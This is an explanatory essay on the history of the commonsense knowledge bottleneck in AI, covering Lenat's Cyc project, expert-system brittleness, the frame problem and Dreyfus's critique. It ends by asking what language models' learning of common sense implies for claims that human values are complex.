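# The commonsense knowledge bottleneck in AI, and what its collapse shows about the complexity of human values

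## Commonsense knowledge and the bottleneck it was thought to be

In artificial intelligence (AI), commonsense knowledge is what almost everyone knows about everyday things and people, and so rarely states. For about half a century, many AI researchers held that machines lacked this knowledge, that writing it all down would be a huge job, and that machines could not easily learn it. The usual example comes from Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist who spent forty years trying to supply the missing knowledge. In it, someone uses a skin-disease diagnosis program to examine his car. He answers its questions by reporting reddish spots on the body, and the program diagnoses measles.

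It is unclear how literally to take this story. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, presented it as a hypothetical: such a program "might decide" that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles. The slides for Lenat's *The Promise and Limitations of AI* (2019) give the program's questions, including whether there are more spots on the trunk than elsewhere, which could also be answered for a car, and its 92.71% confidence in the diagnosis. Stanford Magazine's obituary of Lenat, *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023), says this happened to his Chevy in the 1980s. Whether or not it did, working programs of the period had the same weakness.

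### What counts as common sense

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes Cyc, Lenat's project to enter common sense into a computer by hand. It defines common sense as what encyclopedia writers assume their readers already know, for instance that an object can't be in two places at once. A later paper, also titled *CYC* (Lenat, 1995), gives more examples. Nobody eats while asleep. People can normally see each other's noses but not each other's hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. These hold only by default (a heart surgeon at work can see a patient's heart), and people handle the exceptions without effort too.

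Commonsense knowledge included facts about what people want from early on, at least in John McCarthy's account. McCarthy had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense, and he described its main areas in a lecture of the early 1980s, *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. One was everyday physics. If he spilled the glass of water on his podium, everyone in the room would know, without solving the equations of fluid flow, that the water would not splash ten feet. Another was other people's beliefs, goals, likes and dislikes. A medical program might need the fact that a patient won't take a foul-tasting medicine unless someone convinces him that he needs it.

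People use most of this knowledge without noticing it. In an undated talk, *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat cited two sentences from an encyclopedia saying that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that Wellington was greatly saddened by the news. The text doesn't state who lived longer, but any reader immediately knows that Wellington did. This inference requires knowing that a person lives for one continuous stretch of time, that being saddened requires being conscious, and that being conscious requires being alive. Lenat remarked that it is normally impolite even to mention such facts.

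In that talk, Lenat put the number of commonsense facts at half a million, the things "every child knows." Writing with Feigenbaum, he put it at many hundreds of thousands, perhaps a few million. These were guesses by people who proposed to enter the facts one at a time. Nobody had counted, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

A different premise, that commonsense knowledge is rarely written down, did more to make the problem look hard. In his 1995 article, Lenat argued that commonsense assertions are unlikely to appear in textbooks, dictionaries, magazines or encyclopedias, even those for children, because stating them to another person would confuse or insult that person. If he was right, reading would not be a shortcut, because a machine could process a whole library and still miss what its authors took for granted.

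### Brittleness

Expert systems made the gap visible. These programs reproduce a specialist's judgment in one narrow field, usually with IF-THEN rules. One example is PUFF, which interprets breathing tests. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) reported that it ran on 55 rules, which engineers had drawn from a single lung specialist with the help of 100 cases. One rule combines the severity of an airway obstruction with three other measurements and concludes, with a strength of 0.9, that the disease is emphysema. On 150 new cases, the program's diagnoses matched the expert's roughly 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly a match was defined. People were rightly impressed by results like these.

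McCarthy called expert systems "brittle" because they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually fail to recognise their own limits. His example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis, and that scored on a par with specialists when people used it as intended. McCarthy said that if MYCIN were told a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before that from untreated diarrhea. MYCIN had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for doctors, hospitals, illness or death, so it could not take into account a danger that any layman would point out. Lenat made the same complaint by joking that MYCIN, if asked for help with a broken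 bicycle, would tell you what kind of meningitis you probably have.

McCarthy granted that MYCIN does reasonably well without common sense as long as its user has some, since a real physician would treat the diarrhea. Brittleness is a serious defect only when no competent person checks the program's advice before anyone acts on it. But Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) also observed in *Expert Systems* that such systems often don't state the limits of their knowledge, so the user gets no warning and has to supply the caution as well as the common sense.

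Lenat and Feigenbaum compared the failure to walking off a plateau. A program performs at a high level until it reaches the limit of the knowledge its builders gave it, and then it abruptly becomes incompetent. People also fall off, but their plateau is broader and their fall is gentler, because they have layers of general knowledge beneath their specialist knowledge. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit can try general electronics, then an analogy with water pipes (such as looking for a leak), then switching the circuit off and on or hitting it.

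A rule that Lenat and his colleagues discussed in 1985 illustrates the defect. The rule is roughly that if the doctor asks the patient "do you have X?" and the patient answers yes, the system should conclude that the patient has X. This works in many cases, but it leads to a wrong diagnosis when X is a history of insanity in the family and the patient lies. An engineer can add an exception for anything the patient might lie about, but then somebody has to list those things, and the list goes out of date as social attitudes change. The rule can also fail because the patient misheard the question or misremembered, or because the doctor misunderstood the reply.

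Hardly any of this is medical knowledge. Lenat and colleagues traced the problem to an illusion in the reader. The rule makes sense to us because we already know what doctors, patients and interviews are, but in the program those words are labels without content. If we replaced each of them with a code, so that the rule read "if the result of F083(A, B, C) was D, conclude F002(B, C)", the program would run exactly as before. A human reader given only that version could not say when the rule might fail.

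### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Well before anyone attempted common sense on a large scale, builders of expert systems had trouble getting enough human knowledge into their programs. They called this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and many came to see it as the main limit on AI.

The bottleneck mattered because of a lesson that Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, drew from a decade of building expert systems. He concluded that a program's problem-solving power comes mainly from the specialist knowledge it contains, and only secondarily from the generality or cleverness of its reasoning method. The best evidence was DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of a molecule from laboratory measurements. For one compound, Lenat and Feigenbaum reported, the geometry of three-dimensional space alone allowed 42,867,912 candidate structures. Rules about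 chemical valence cut these to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading a mass spectrograph reduced the number to 1,284,792, chemical first principles to 1,074,648, and rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data to exactly one. Chemical knowledge had narrowed the candidates so far that a better search method would have had little left to do. This is one problem from one program, and Lenat and Feigenbaum chose it to make their case, but most builders of expert systems came to accept the general lesson.

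So progress depended on acquiring knowledge, which was slow. Feigenbaum wrote that experts know more than they realize. Much of what they use is good guessing and good practice that textbooks don't record, and it comes out only when someone works through many specific cases with them. Lenat's talk describes a cycle in which the expert explains how to solve the problem, the engineer programs it, the program fails, and the expert recalls something else he forgot to mention. Lenat estimated that perhaps twenty or thirty people in the world had the skill to run this process.

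The origin of the bottleneck idea is less clear than the usual credit suggests. One textbook chapter, *Learning Linear Causal Models*, credits it to Feigenbaum's 1977 paper. Another, *Knowledge Engineering*, written from within the DENDRAL project, cites work from 1970 that had already identified putting specialist knowledge into a program as the bottleneck. In the earliest version of DENDRAL, even the atomic weight of carbon was written into the program code, and a programmer had to change that code whenever a new element or isotope was needed.

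For a narrow speciality, the bottleneck was manageable. PUFF took less than 50 hours of the expert's time, under an hour per rule. But at that rate, half a million commonsense facts would take about 230 working years, not counting the engineers' time, and Lenat estimated that building such a knowledge base would take about 250 person-years. Commonsense knowledge is also harder to elicit, because the facts are too obvious for anyone to think of mentioning. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, recalled in Edge's *Expertise vs. Common Sense* that a student's program had earned the equivalent of an A in first-year calculus at MIT. He added that by 1980 there were thousands of specialised programs, yet none could do what a typical five-year-old can.

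### Three further ideas

Pretrained language models eventually got much of this knowledge into machines. A pretrained language model is a neural network (a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters) trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text, before any further training. At each position in the text, the network assigns a probability *p* to the fragment that actually comes next and receives a penalty of −log₂ *p*. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.014 bits for 0.99. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the total penalty. Nobody enters a fact at any stage. But suppose the sentences about Napoleon and Wellington continue with "the man who outlived the other was". A network that assigns a high probability to "Wellington" receives a smaller penalty than one that divides the probability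 evenly between the two names. Training therefore reinforces whatever internal machinery gets such cases right, even though no author ever wrote down the rule that a person must be alive to be sad.

An objective, or utility function, is the rule a system uses to score outcomes, and the system tries to maximise that score. When outcomes are uncertain, it picks the action with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability. Suppose a delivery robot earns one point per parcel delivered and loses five per parcel broken. A fast route delivers ten and breaks one, for a score of 5, while a slow route delivers eight and breaks none, for a score of 8, so the robot takes the slow route. If the penalty for breakage drops to one point, the fast route scores 9 and the robot takes it instead. The roads, the parcels and the robot's information are the same in both cases.

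Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces something. For example, the 18-character program print("ab"*500000) produces a million-character string of "ab" repeated 500,000 times. If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results, almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself will reproduce it. There are far fewer short programs than possible lists, so fewer than one in a million such lists have a program more than 20 bits shorter than themselves. The first million digits of pi look as patternless as the coin tosses, but a short program generates them.

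Conditional description length is the length of the shortest program that produces something when other information is already given. If the million coin tosses are already in a file on the computer, a program that prints the file is very short. Something that requires a very long program to produce from nothing may therefore require only a short one given the right background information, and a trained language model might provide that information.

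The acquisition bottleneck was a claim about how much work it takes people to move knowledge into a program, not about how much knowledge there is. A telephone directory has a long description, but a scanner can copy it in minutes. Common sense may be as bulky as Lenat supposed, since pretraining required only that text contain enough of it in a form that a learning procedure could use.

### Knowing what someone wants and being moved by it

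A system can represent a person's wishes accurately and give them no weight. When a program discounts the lying patient's answer because he wants to hide his family's history, it uses a correct belief about his wishes against him, ideally for his own good. A con artist does the same with worse intentions, and does it better the more he understands his victim. For the delivery robot, a fact about what somebody wants is like a fact about the roads. It changes what the robot does only through the objective, which may reward satisfying the wish, reward exploiting it, or leave it out.

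Early writers on AI had little reason to distinguish understanding a user's intent from serving it. Feigenbaum described the goal of the field as an intelligent agent that uses its knowledge of the user's world to understand his intent, fill in what he left vague and correct his mistakes. He assumed that an agent that understood the intent would serve it. This was a safe assumption for a rule-based adviser on lung function, because the program only printed a report.

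The distinction also bears on the claim, made by some researchers who worry about advanced AI, that human values are complex. They mean that what people care about has no short description, so anyone who tries to write it out as an objective will leave out something important. Lenat and McCarthy used to make a similar claim about common sense, and large language models have since learned much of common sense from text. That raises the question of whether researchers should revise the claim about values.

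## The view that common sense must be written by hand: Cyc

Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and worked on it until his death in 2023. He planned for people to write common sense into a program by hand until it held enough to understand ordinary text. The program would then learn mostly by reading. Once it had caught up with what humans have written down, it would discover new things by running experiments. Cyc was probably the most serious attempt to write common sense down, and Lenat, unusually, predicted publicly what would happen and when.

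### Why Lenat saw no shortcut

Before Cyc, Lenat had written two programs, AM and Eurisko, that searched for interesting new concepts in mathematics and other fields. Both did well early on and then stopped making progress. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, attributed this to how little knowledge they contained. He argued that people learn mostly at the fringe of what they already know, so a system that starts with very little knowledge learns very slowly, and that even Eurisko held only a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. He called the missing commonsense knowledge base "the major bottleneck" to automated knowledge acquisition. If he was right, a program with a better learning algorithm but equally little knowledge would stall too.

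In 1985 Lenat and colleagues had borrowed from Minsky an account of why knowledge helps people learn. People rarely learn a new thing from scratch. Instead, they find something similar that they already know and record how the new thing differs. A child who asks whether a Volkswagen will grow up to be a big car is making this kind of comparison, but wrongly. The more people know, the better their chance of finding a close match, so each new item should take less work than the last.

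Lenat saw two ways to build up the initial stock of knowledge. The first was to work out everything that evolution has put into a newborn, build it into a machine with a suitable body, and raise the machine for years, including through kindergarten. The second, which he chose, was to write down the tens of millions of things that a newspaper writer assumes every reader knows.

Lenat ruled out having the machine collect the facts from text because he thought the idea was circular. His 1995 article gave the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and a second version with "advocated" in place of "feared." "They" refers to the police in the first and the demonstrators in the second. Sentence pairs like this, where changing a word or two alters what a pronoun refers to, are now called Winograd schemas. A reader needs to know something about police and demonstrators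 to interpret the two sentences, but the machine was supposed to get that knowledge by reading. Lenat added that statistics about which words occur together do not resolve such questions, so people would have to "prime the pump" by hand. He recalled that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd began the job because they saw no alternative, though they knew they had little chance of success.

### How Cyc represents a fact

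Cyc's builders wrote its knowledge in a formal language called CycL. A typical entry, or assertion, is a list in parentheses that starts with a relation and then names the things it relates. LessWrong's entry on Cyc gives this example, which means that Lenat is an AI researcher:

`(#$isa #$DouglasLenat #$AIResearcher)`

It also gives a rule, in which the terms that begin with a question mark are variables:

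`(#$implies (#$and (#$isa ?OBJ ?SUBSET) (#$genls ?SUBSET ?SUPERSET)) (#$isa ?OBJ ?SUPERSET))`

In English, an object that belongs to a category also belongs to any larger category containing it. If someone has also entered that AI researchers are people, `(#$genls #$AIResearcher #$Person)`, the program can match the variables to these entries and derive that Lenat is a person.

"You have to be awake to eat" takes the same form. With simplified names, it might look like this:

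`(#$implies (#$and (#$isa ?MEAL #$Eating) (#$doneBy ?MEAL ?WHO)) (#$awakeDuring ?WHO ?MEAL))`

If the program also contains the fact that Lenat ate lunch at noon on Monday, it can derive that he was awake at noon, which contradicts any record that he was asleep all day. Lenat described a working 1995 prototype that looked for contradictions of this kind in databases. It was meant to catch errors such as an employee whose hiring date comes before his birth.

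A few general assertions can replace many specific ones. By 1995 Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations. Its builders entered one general assertion, that two professions are more or less unrelated unless one is a specialization of the other, and about a thousand like "surgeons are doctors," instead of a million like "surgeons are rarely masons."

To allow for exceptions, Cyc treats an assertion as true by default and attaches it to one or more contexts, each with its own assumptions. For example, the assertion that you can usually see other people's noses belongs to a context that assumes adequate light, while the assertion that you can't see anything belongs to the context of total darkness. The two don't conflict, because an assertion can be used in another context only together with its assumptions, and there isn't adequate light in total darkness. Defaults also offer a partial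 answer to the frame problem, the question of how a reasoner can represent, or ignore, everything an action leaves unchanged.

Expert systems of the time often attached a numerical certainty to each rule. Cyc's builders mostly avoided this, because nobody knows whether the right figure is 0.99 or 0.9998, and the numbers become unmanageable once dozens of people are making them up for hundreds of thousands of rules. Instead, they could record that one assertion is less likely than another. The program collects the arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them.

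### How an inference uses the facts

In 1985 Lenat and colleagues illustrated Cyc's purpose with a rule about a patient who answers yes to "do you have X?" Cyc was supposed to work out the exceptions to such rules that an engineer would otherwise add by hand.

When the expert enters the rule, the program prompts him to say what an interview question is, and he files it under "querying," a category that already exists. Later someone requests all the ways the interview question can fail. The program has no stored answer, but it has a definition for computing one. It lists the steps in the action, finds the conditions each step requires, and negates them. Querying involves communicating and remembering. Communicating requires that the listener can understand and that the speaker wants to communicate, and remembering requires accuracy.

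Negating these conditions gives six exceptions. The patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer, or not wanted to tell the truth. The doctor may have misunderstood the reply, misremembered what it signified, or not really wanted to ask the question. The program can also judge the last exception unlikely, because doctors provide a service to patients. It can infer that patients sometimes lie about their family history from a general fact about communication, so nobody had to enter this separately. The same general fact would apply to a witness in court or a customer returning a coat.

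This is a good illustration of why one might want common sense in a program. But Lenat and colleagues only described what Cyc would propose, using a handful of entries, and reported no trial on real diagnoses.

Their own criticism of expert systems also applies to Cyc, at least in part. Like an expert system, Cyc would run the same if someone replaced its words with arbitrary codes. They replied that Cyc's entries are so heavily interrelated that they amount to nothing more than their interconnections. This is partly right, since the links produce the six exceptions. But a person made the link between an interview question and querying, using common sense that the program lacked. Ordinary text isn't already sorted under the right headings, so a program that reads on its own has to do the sorting itself.

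### What the builders found in the encyclopedia

Lenat's team planned to start by encoding about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different as possible. For each article they would encode the stated facts, then what the author had assumed the reader knew, then whatever was needed to understand those assumptions, until no unstated assumptions remained. The first article they tried was three sentences about coke, the fuel. The unstated facts included that half a piece of coke is still coke, that people group fuels by what they do rather than how they look, and that an industrial process usually yields something worth more than what went into it.

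This last fact belongs to a group that surprised them. The article doesn't explain why anyone would turn coal into coke, because it assumes that readers understand economics and, more generally, what motivates people. The example of Napoleon and Wellington also required facts about motives. To explain why Wellington would have heard of Napoleon's death, the team had to explain why a chain of people would pass the news along, and they settled on curiosity in the listeners and self-importance in the speakers. So they entered a tree of human goals, with preservation of the species, self-preservation and emotional well-being at the top, and curiosity, love, vengeance, and the dread of pain or of unavenged wrongs further down.

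They called the tree incomplete and naive, but it had helped them explain several gaps between sentences. So by 1985 people were already writing down, as part of common sense, a rough description of what humans want. Cyc used this description to explain behaviour, such as why a messenger might hurry to be the first to tell Wellington, and not as the program's own objective.

### The forecasts and what happened

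The 1985 plan covered roughly a decade. The team would encode the 400 articles themselves. Then, between 1988 and 1993, ten to fifty lightly trained workers would encode the remaining 99% of about 30,000 articles by copying and editing similar entries. For example, a worker could copy the entry for pewter and edit it to describe Britannia metal. Most articles were one paragraph long, and the team assumed that a worker could encode a paragraph a day. At that rate, the work would take about 30,000 working days, or 150 person-years at 200 days a year.

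In his undated talk from the same period, Lenat estimated 250 person-years for half a million facts. The figure most often quoted from 1986 is at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. The estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because the 150 person-years cover only the workers who type in the articles.

The forecasts for Cyc's size were bolder. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), Lenat reported about half a million entries and expected about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. At about that point, he predicted, letting the system learn from online text would become cheaper than entering facts by hand. He jokingly answered the title's question with an exact date, September 1, 1994. In 1990, Lenat and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base they had in mind would contain around 100 million axioms.

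Progress was much slower. By 1995, according to Lenat's summary, the team had put in a person-century of work and entered about one million axioms by hand. The program had inferred and stored millions more, but the total was still far short of 50 million. The comparison is rough because the team had changed Cyc's language in the meantime, so an "entry" of 1989 may not be equivalent to an "axiom" of 1995. Lenat had forecast progress by counting entries, but he came to think that the exact count was a red herring. He reasoned, fairly, that one good general rule can replace a million specific ones.

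The point at which the program would take over also moved. In the 1995 article, Lenat wrote that the plan had always been to enter a million axioms as a "critical mass" for learning, about as many as the team had just finished entering. In 1989, the expected point had been around fifty times that number. Lenat now wrote that Cyc was moving toward the transition, and that he had very high hopes for machine learning and language understanding over the next ten years.

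Cyc had about 5 million assertions in 2012, according to LessWrong's entry, eighteen years after the crossover was due. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a new company, Lucid, was starting to commercialize Cyc. One of its projects helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies from plain-English queries like "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and was meant to show the chain of reasoning behind each match. The product was respectable, but to build it Lucid had to add new information to the knowledge base, as developers of expert systems had always done.

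Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the final totals at about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars, and concludes that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Two thousand person-years is the upper end of the 1986 estimate, so by that estimate Cyc got all the labour it needed. Its 30 million assertions are about 120 times the 250,000 rules in that estimate, though rules are only one kind of assertion.

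These totals also allow a rough check on the claim that each new fact would be easier to add than the last. By 1995 the team had entered about 10,000 axioms per person-year, and the average over the project's whole life was about 15,000 assertions per person-year. That is a 50 percent increase in three decades, when the plan was for the effort per fact to fall steeply. The measure is crude, because the person-years include programming and work for clients. Most of the 30 million assertions also date from after 2012, so the later rate must have been higher than the average. Some of that late growth was probably specialist material for customers, which is easier to encode than common sense because somebody has usually written it down already. Still, the figures show no sign that Cyc had begun to acquire knowledge on its own.

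Liu also blamed the project's secrecy for the lack of any evidence that Cyc had general intelligence. Secrecy makes it hard to be sure what Cyc could do. But a company trying to sell Cyc had a strong reason to demonstrate a machine that could learn by reading, so its silence is fairly strong evidence that it didn't have one.

### Lenat's claims after forty years

Lenat was wrong that nobody could get common sense into a machine without writing it down first, the claim that mattered most to his case. He and his colleagues wrote in 1985 that there was "no way to finesse this." They added that an online encyclopedia would be of little use because AI could draw practically nothing from raw text, which was true at the time. By 1995 Lenat was claiming more broadly that machine learning and language understanding would probably never scale up by themselves. Language models have since learned to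 resolve pronouns like the one in his police example by predicting text, without a hand-built knowledge base.

Lenat's mistake was narrower than it looks. His whole method depended on an assumption in the 1985 plan that the sentences in encyclopedia articles provide enough structure and context for someone to extract the common sense behind them. So he already believed that a suitable reader can recover unstated knowledge from text. But he thought the reader had to be a person, looking at one sentence at a time and asking himself what he had taken for granted. Training a neural network on an enormous amount of text also turned out to recover much of this knowledge. The amount of text probably matters a great deal, and it is far more than anyone could have processed in 1985.

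Lenat's other main claim, that a large enough hand-built base would start to learn by itself, is harder to judge because the threshold has varied from one million to 100 million axioms. The claim failed by the standard of the 1995 article, which set the threshold at a million. A defender can still call it untested, because Cyc never reached 100 million. It's not clear what count would have persuaded Lenat to give up.

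The 1985 paper was better on this point because it proposed measures of success other than size, such as how much Cyc improved other programs connected to it and how often its analogies got a program past a problem that would break an expert system. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the mid-1990s, never reported results on public benchmarks, so these measures did not show whether Cyc had succeeded.

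Much of what Lenat believed has held up. Programs were brittle because they lacked common sense, as he said, and there turned out to be a lot of it to acquire. His idea that a broad base of knowledge makes further learning easier also looks right, although the evidence for it came from pretraining and not from Cyc.

He also saw early on that explicit knowledge could work alongside statistics. In 1995 he proposed using Cyc as a final check after a statistical program had processed a sentence. In his example, a typing error has Huck rest his bare toes on a "warm rough wooden sock." Socks and toes often occur together, so a simple statistical program would not flag the error, but a program with entries about socks and wood could work out that the writer meant "dock." Today's language models can probably catch this particular error unaided. A system like Cyc can still offer an answer whose every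 step a person can read, and individual assertions that a person can find and correct. Whether that justifies the work of building the knowledge base by hand depends on how much the user needs to check the answer, and that need is greater when choosing patients for a clinical study than when fixing a typing error.

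## The view that neither rules nor learning would be enough

Lenat thought that people would have to write common sense into machines by hand, and that the machines could then learn the rest by reading. Other researchers and philosophers doubted that anyone could write it by hand, and some also doubted that machines could easily learn it. These doubts are separate because people can learn some things that nobody can write down. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, remarked that ordinary language can't express what people know about how to recognise a particular face. Yet babies learn to recognise faces within months. Conversely, anyone can write down a PIN, but nobody can learn it by studying other people's PINs. So Cyc's failure is good evidence about writing common sense down but only weak evidence about learning it.

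### The frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that would choose its actions by proving, in formal logic, that they would achieve its goal. They treated the world as a series of situations, with each action leading from one situation to the next. They used the term "fluents" for facts that can change between situations, such as whether John is at home.

Their example was a telephone call. The caller has a telephone and a telephone book, the person he wants is at home, and that person's number is in the book. One rule says that anyone who looks up a listed number then knows it. Another says that anyone who has a telephone and dials the number of a person who is at home gets into conversation with that person. In formal logic, these premises don't imply that the caller can look up the number, dial it and talk, though they seem to. The rule about dialing applies only if he has a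 telephone when he dials, and the premises establish only that he had one before he opened the book. They don't rule out that looking up a number makes telephones vanish, or makes the other person leave home.

McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by extending the rule about looking up numbers to state that the caller keeps his possessions and the other person stays where he is. They admitted that this was ad hoc, and noted that with *n* actions and *m* fluents (facts that can change), someone might have to write *m* × *n* statements about what does not change. With 10 actions and 100 fluents, that is up to 1,000 statements. If each action changes five fluents, 50 statements cover the changes and the other 950 describe what stays the same.

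Brachman and Levesque (2003), in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, put the figure twice as high, because a fact can stay true or stay false and each case needs its own statement. They listed making linguini and electing a new prime minister of Canada among the actions that do not change an object's colour. The total also grows much faster than the program. By the original count, 1,000 actions and 500,000 changeable facts would need up to 500 million statements, more than sixteen times as many as Cyc ever held.

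The name comes from a remedy proposed in the 1969 paper. A programmer would attach a list of fluents to a "frame," describe each action by what it changes, and presume that everything else in the frame stays the same. People reason like this all the time. But the presumption has exceptions that nobody can list in advance, and classical logic can't accommodate them, because adding a premise never cancels a conclusion. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that moving an object doesn't change its colour, unless someone moves it into a pot of paint. Researchers developed new logics that allowed for exceptions, but found that these could give the wrong answer even in very simple stories.

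Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, showed that ordinary logic can often do the job if the programmer organises the rules by fact instead of by action. For each fact he writes one rule, called a successor-state axiom, that covers everything that can change it. The general form, for a fact F and an action a, is:

`F holds after a if and only if (a makes F true) or (F held before, and a does not make F false)`

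In an example from Brachman and Levesque, an object is broken after an action if and only if the action was dropping it and it is fragile, or the action was exploding a bomb next to it, or it was already broken and the action was not repairing it. Talking on the phone is none of these actions, so a vase is broken after a call if and only if it was broken before. The program can derive this without anyone having written that phone calls don't affect vases.

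For 10 actions and 100 facts, the programmer now writes 100 of these axioms and 10 more that state when each action is possible. That makes 110, plus some short statements that the ten actions are all different. The saving is real because an axiom's length depends on how many actions affect its fact, which is usually few.

Reiter called this "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his subtitle. The method requires actions to have definite effects, so it has trouble with a coin toss. It also assumes that the programmer has listed everything that can change each fact. If he forgets that sitting on a vase breaks it, the program will conclude that a vase is intact after someone sits on it. Thielscher (1999) pointed out in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that successor-state axioms reduce what people have to write but leave a problem of inference. A program that keeps a full picture of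 the world still has to carry all 100 facts forward through every action, which takes 2,000 small steps for a plan of 20 actions. Even so, the technical problem is more or less solved, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

This problem was about how much people have to write, and McCarthy and Hayes never predicted that it couldn't be solved. They called their remedies very tentative. A compact way of writing the rules would show that the difficulty was temporary, and Reiter supplied one 22 years later.

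They also briefly considered an approach that needed no rules. Someone might create an intelligent machine without understanding intelligence, by simulating natural selection among computer programs. They thought this might succeed, but expected that trying to understand intelligence would probably succeed sooner. They also warned that a program whose intelligence its designer didn't understand "might get out of control." Training a neural network is much closer to simulating natural selection than to the approach they took, though the two aren't the same.

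### Knowing what is relevant

Reiter's method did not address one difficulty from the 1969 paper. In that paper's example, a telephone call can fail because someone has torn out the page or inked over the number, because the caller is blind, or because the other person has suddenly fallen ill. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven such possibilities and observed that they could extend the list indefinitely, so nobody could rule out each one separately.

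Philosophers found a similar but more general difficulty in the frame problem. Daniel Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs about the world can update them when it acts, to keep them roughly accurate. Jerry Fodor asked in 1983 how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-examine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the question with a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. The robot has to change its record of where the cup is, but not of the room's temperature or the teapot's position. If a spoon was in the cup, the robot has to update the spoon's position too. The robot could check every fact it has stored, but with anything like a person's stock of facts, it would be checking an enormous list every time it turned a motor.

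Most programs avoided this by changing only the facts that an action directly alters and leaving the rest alone, which Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. It takes little computation, but it misses indirect effects, such as what happens to the spoon. Fodor asked when the robot could be sure it had checked enough, and called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking."

Telling the robot to check only what is relevant doesn't solve the problem, because relevance depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now ready to fill, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that a patch of shelf is now bare. A programmer can write rules about which facts matter in which context, but the program then needs more rules about which features of the scene matter for recognising the context, and so on. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known critic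 of early AI, called this a regress of contexts. Fodor added that nobody can rule anything out in advance, since a good analogy may come from a field that had seemed irrelevant.

He also attacked the presumption that most things don't change. In his deliberately silly example, every particle is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's fridge is on, so switching the fridge off changes every particle in the universe. The presumption is true only given a sensible choice of what to count as a thing, and Fodor didn't see what principle a machine could use to make that choice.

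Some critics reply that a large store of facts needn't be slow to use, since search engines find every page containing two unrelated words among billions of pages in a fraction of a second. This is true, but the puzzle was how the program would choose those two words to search for. Another reply is that people miss consequences too, as any novice chess player knows, so a machine only needs a rough boundary around what it considers. Fodor answered that this leaves open where to draw the boundary. His objection applies to a programmer who has to state the boundary in rules, but much less to a learning system, since training might produce a boundary about as good as a person's without anyone stating it. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, doubted that these larger objections had more than a superficial connection with the original problem.

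Dennett thought AI had uncovered a new and deep problem about knowledge, which doesn't imply that machines will fail to solve it. Fodor made the stronger claim that there is a fundamental barrier to any computational account of how people settle what to believe. A program that talked sensibly about almost any subject, and raised the right considerations without a list of what matters in each situation, would be strong evidence against this. A defender could still make the narrower claim that inference over stored sentences can't do this, which a neural network's success wouldn't refute.

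### Bodies, needs and culture

Dreyfus began arguing with AI researchers in the mid-1960s, while he was teaching at MIT. He thought they were looking for common sense in the wrong form. *What Computers Can't Do* has a chapter each on the role of the body in intelligent behaviour, how people behave in an orderly way without following rules, and how human needs shape the situations people are in.

He later developed the case with his brother Stuart, a professor of industrial engineering. Their 1988 paper *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* suggested that people may not normally use commonsense knowledge at all. They may instead have know-how, meaning that they know what to do in a vast number of particular cases. A child plays with liquids and solids every day for several years and learns how typical ones behave and how to respond. When researchers tried to write out the physics behind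 this, they either needed more common sense to interpret their own rules or ended up with formulas too complicated to be in any child's head. The brothers concluded that there may be no theory of everyday physics to find. The same might be true of social life, which people learn by growing up in a culture.

They drew on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who argued that someone using a hammer exercises a skill, in a setting of tools, purposes and social roles, without needing to consult a description of hammers. They also cited Heidegger's teacher, Edmund Husserl, who spent about 25 years trying to spell out how people represent everyday objects. He kept having to include more of their everyday understanding, and at 75 he called the work an "infinite task." They noted that Minsky had once predicted that a generation would be enough to substantially solve the problem of creating artificial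 intelligence, but by 1982 he told a reporter that it was one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

One philosopher's failure with pen and paper is weak evidence about what a funded team with computers could do. Still, the brothers wrote with great confidence that the attempt to capture common sense in rules had already failed. Cyc, a hand-built knowledge base, was the best test of this over the following decades. It would have counted against them if it had come to understand ordinary text, but it never did. They were about as right as anyone in claiming that people can't write common sense down in usable form.

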